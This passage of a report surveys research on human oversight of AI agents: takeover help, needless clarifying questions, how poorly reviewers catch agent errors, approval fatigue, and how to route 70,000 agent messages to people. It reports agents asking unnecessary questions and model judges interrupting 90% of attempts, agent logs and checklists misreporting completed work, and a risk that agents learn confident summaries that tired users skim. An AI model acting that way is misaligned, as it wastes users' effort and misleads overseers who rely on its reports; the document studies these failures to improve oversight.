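Human takeover raised Qwen2.5-VL's success on complete tasks from one of 15 (6.7%) to ten (66.7%). When people helped only if the agent asked, it completed just one more task than it had without help, because it made only about three requests despite having failed 14 tasks on its own. On basic operations, neither model asked for help.

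Across the benchmark's thirteen programs, a person needs an average of 14.8 seconds for a basic operation and 83.1 seconds for a complete task. The last column shows that the experts spent longer than that average when they took over a basic operation, and between 57% and 75% of it when they took over a complete task. The VSCode tasks may be longer or shorter than average, but the experts' times don't count time spent watching. Much of the gain from takeover probably came from having an expert do the difficult parts.

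Having a person take over would make more sense for long jobs in which a few seconds of correction save hours of work. *ProSoftArena* didn't test this, since even its longest tasks take a person only about eleven minutes.

### Questions nobody needed to ask

Agents can also ask users too many questions. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, describe a user who tells an agent to send the draft addressed to Sam. Only one draft fits, but the agent asks which one the user means. Four of the five small models they studied asked needless questions on more than 80% of clear requests, and the fifth did so on about 36%. The researchers chose these models because they asked too much, so the rates don't apply to models in general.

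In four of the five models, the internal activations marked the request as clear, yet the model still asked a question, so making these models better at detecting ambiguity would not help. Adding an instruction to the prompt made the problem worse. The researchers removed most of the simulated supervisor's work by adjusting the activations only when they marked the request as clear and the model was about to ask a question. The supervisor was a fixed rule, and human annotators agreed closely with its verdicts.

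Three models often repeated a question that the user had already answered. They stopped when the software included the agent's own earlier question in its context. A developer whose agents ask people too many questions should check for this kind of omission before trying a more complicated fix.

### How well people find an agent's errors

A person who approves an agent's work has to notice errors in it. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested this in three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and shows the user its plan, its actions and screenshots.

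In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent failed to find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. In another task, a participant added side dishes to a pizza order. The log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two.

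The study also showed that some things only the user can decide. The price depended on whether the family lived in Washington State, and the agent assumed they did not. Only two participants noticed. Another participant received five of six recipes and decided that was good enough. Participants also changed their minds once they saw the first results, so they would still have been needed even if they had given complete instructions at the start.

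In the second study, the researchers summarised finished runs in different ways and asked participants whether the answers were correct. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, which may explain part of the gap. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable, which doesn't show that the agent carried it out correctly.

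The third study compared the ordinary display with a new one, which linked the checklist to the log and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, half of them wrong.

| Result | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

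The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy rose slightly because they rejected two correct answers with the ordinary display and none with the new one. So the new display did not help them catch more errors, but it made them more confident about the errors they missed. With so few people, the time saving could be due to chance, and the rise in misplaced confidence is only just beyond what chance could explain.

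The researchers wrote the checklist by hand from the agent's log, so if the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist showed a green tick. The reviewer needed a comparison with the source but got a neater version of the agent's own report. Many such displays would have the same weakness.

If two reviewers made mistakes independently, both would accept about 21% of the wrong answers. The real share is probably higher, because a plausible process is likely to persuade both of them. The participants all had experience with agents and had up to about five minutes for each answer. Several said they would put in less effort in everyday use.

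Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied people who supervised an agent on web pages designed to manipulate visitors. On one page, an agent running GPT-4o consented to personalised advertising because it took consent to be required for a subscription. With people supervising, the agent avoided more of the manipulation, but some still worked. Supervision also narrowed people's attention and took mental effort. In a system with several agents, a person who concentrates on one exchange may similarly miss what is happening in another.

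### Why approvals become automatic

An agent may ask for permission dozens of times a day, and nearly all of its requests may be harmless. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people then stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. People also tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, particularly if they see it before forming their own view.

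In the longer term, people who supervise an automated process get less practice at the work itself, so they are least prepared to step in when the automation fails. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues apply it to agents, with the example of a planner who hasn't calculated a delay figure for two years and may no longer notice an implausible one.

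Training a model on user approval could create a feedback loop. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the model may learn to produce confident summaries that users check less carefully. Readers have preferred some relayed texts to more cautious originals, which suggests how this could start.

This is a position paper, so it doesn't measure how approval rates change over time, and some of the evidence it cites comes from other activities, such as writing essays with a language model. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. The paper responds that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas an agent requests permission for one step of a plan that is already running. This explains why approving is harder than searching, but not why practice wouldn't help. The case for approval fatigue is plausible, but how quickly it sets in with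 agents is still unknown.

### More messages than anyone can read

Agents can exchange more messages than a person has time to review, even one who never gets tired. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the OpenAI agents involved in a July 2026 security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

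At 30 seconds each, reading them all would take

70,000 × 30 s ≈ 580 hours

or more than fourteen working weeks of 40 hours. Thirty seconds is an assumption, and it is too short for a long file or for checking a claim against its source. Fourteen people could finish in about a week, but then nobody would have read the whole exchange, and they could easily miss a problem that only appears when two messages are read together.

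A sample is much cheaper. Reading 300 randomly chosen messages takes two and a half hours. If 1% of all messages have a certain fault, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If only seven of the 70,000 messages have the fault, the chance that the sample includes any of them is about 3%. A sample therefore works well for finding out whether agents often drop the source of a figure, but it is almost useless for stopping a single message that matters. Even when a faulty message is in the sample, the reader still has to recognise the fault.

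### Choosing what reaches a person

Since nobody can read everything, a developer has to choose which messages reach a person and when.

| Design | What it can catch | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every message | Errors visible in the text | What a tired reader overlooks | Long reading and waiting times |
| Approval by risk | Harmful or irreversible actions | False claims in routine messages | Rules about what counts as risky |
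| Sampling | Frequent faults | Rare faults | A fixed amount of reading |
| Questions from the agent | Gaps that the agent detects | Errors it makes without hesitation | Interruptions, some of them needless |
| Direct contact between people | Misunderstood intentions, false identities | Errors that neither person knows about | Time from both people |

Requiring a reviewer to approve every message gives them the most chances to notice an error but the least time to check each message. It also delays the agents, who wait for more than three hours if a run has twenty handoffs and the reviewer takes ten minutes to respond to each. This design suits a short exchange in which every message has serious consequences.

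Requiring approval only for risky actions, such as payments, deletions and publication, saves the planner's attention. Software should enforce the rules, because an agent that misjudges an action may also misjudge whether it needs permission. But the claim "Delays fell by 8%" isn't an action, so the researcher would pass it to the analyst without approval. The planner would first see the consequences when the finished report needed approval for publication. At that point she needs the operator's table next to the report, as well as a button to approve it.

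Mitchell and colleagues suggest showing related changes together once the agent has completed a logical unit of work. The planner could then compare the figure, the calculation and the conclusion in one sitting. She would interrupt her own work less often, although the agents might have to redo more if she found a mistake. She could also write down her own estimate before seeing the agent's, so that the agent's figure doesn't influence hers.

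Well-chosen questions from an agent place little burden on people. Participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues liked such questions and wanted more of them, though two wanted them collected into a single interruption. The agents in *ProSoftArena* seldom asked questions, so a developer shouldn't rely only on the agent to decide when to ask. Software can send a question automatically when a required field is empty or two sources give different figures.

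Only indirect evidence suggests that direct contact between people helps. A short call to the sender would reveal a reversed argument like those in the stance study, and a call to a known number would have helped the agents that checked their owner's identity through a supposedly stolen account. Contacting someone directly to thank them or apologize also shows effort, which a polished email no longer reliably shows. Calls leave no record unless somebody writes one, and they are practical for only a few decisions.

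Developers can test whether any of these designs works by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewer finds. Software has to remove the planted errors before another agent uses them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a break, a change of task or more training for reviewers who start to miss errors. They acknowledge that employers could also use records of these tests to monitor employees.

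### Where software should do the reviewing

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Adding a person to a check that software already does well can therefore make the result worse, for example if she overrules a correct warning.

Software has the clearest advantage over people in checks with a definite answer, such as whether a figure matches its source or whether a message has all its required fields. Singh and Pawar's number matcher, given the correct values, found most of the planted errors in the first agent's output. People in the study of the two displays accepted nearly half of the wrong answers, though the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. A program can also apply the same test to all 70,000 messages, while a person's concentration may lapse. This leaves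 the planner more time for questions the program can't answer, such as whether an average for eleven routes is good enough for a decision about the whole city.

Model judges may object too often, so they need more caution. Four models in *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) acted as teachers who watched a simulated student solve a problem and could interrupt once. They interrupted in 90% of cases, on average after only 18% of the student's reasoning. Two interrupted at least 98% of the attempts that would have succeeded anyway. About a quarter of the interruptions turned a wrong answer into a right one, but 5% did the reverse. Fifty people who played the teacher on a set of brain teasers interrupted less often and later than the models.

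When the models were given the complete reasoning and told whether the answer was right, they interrupted only 54% of the time, and less than 3% when the student had succeeded. A reviewer in a deployed system isn't told whether the answer is right, so it wouldn't improve as much. It could still wait until an agent finished a unit of work and compare the result with the source before objecting. If it objected to nine messages in ten, as these models did with the unfinished attempts, and passed each objection to the planner, she would still have to read about 63,000 of the 70,000 messages.
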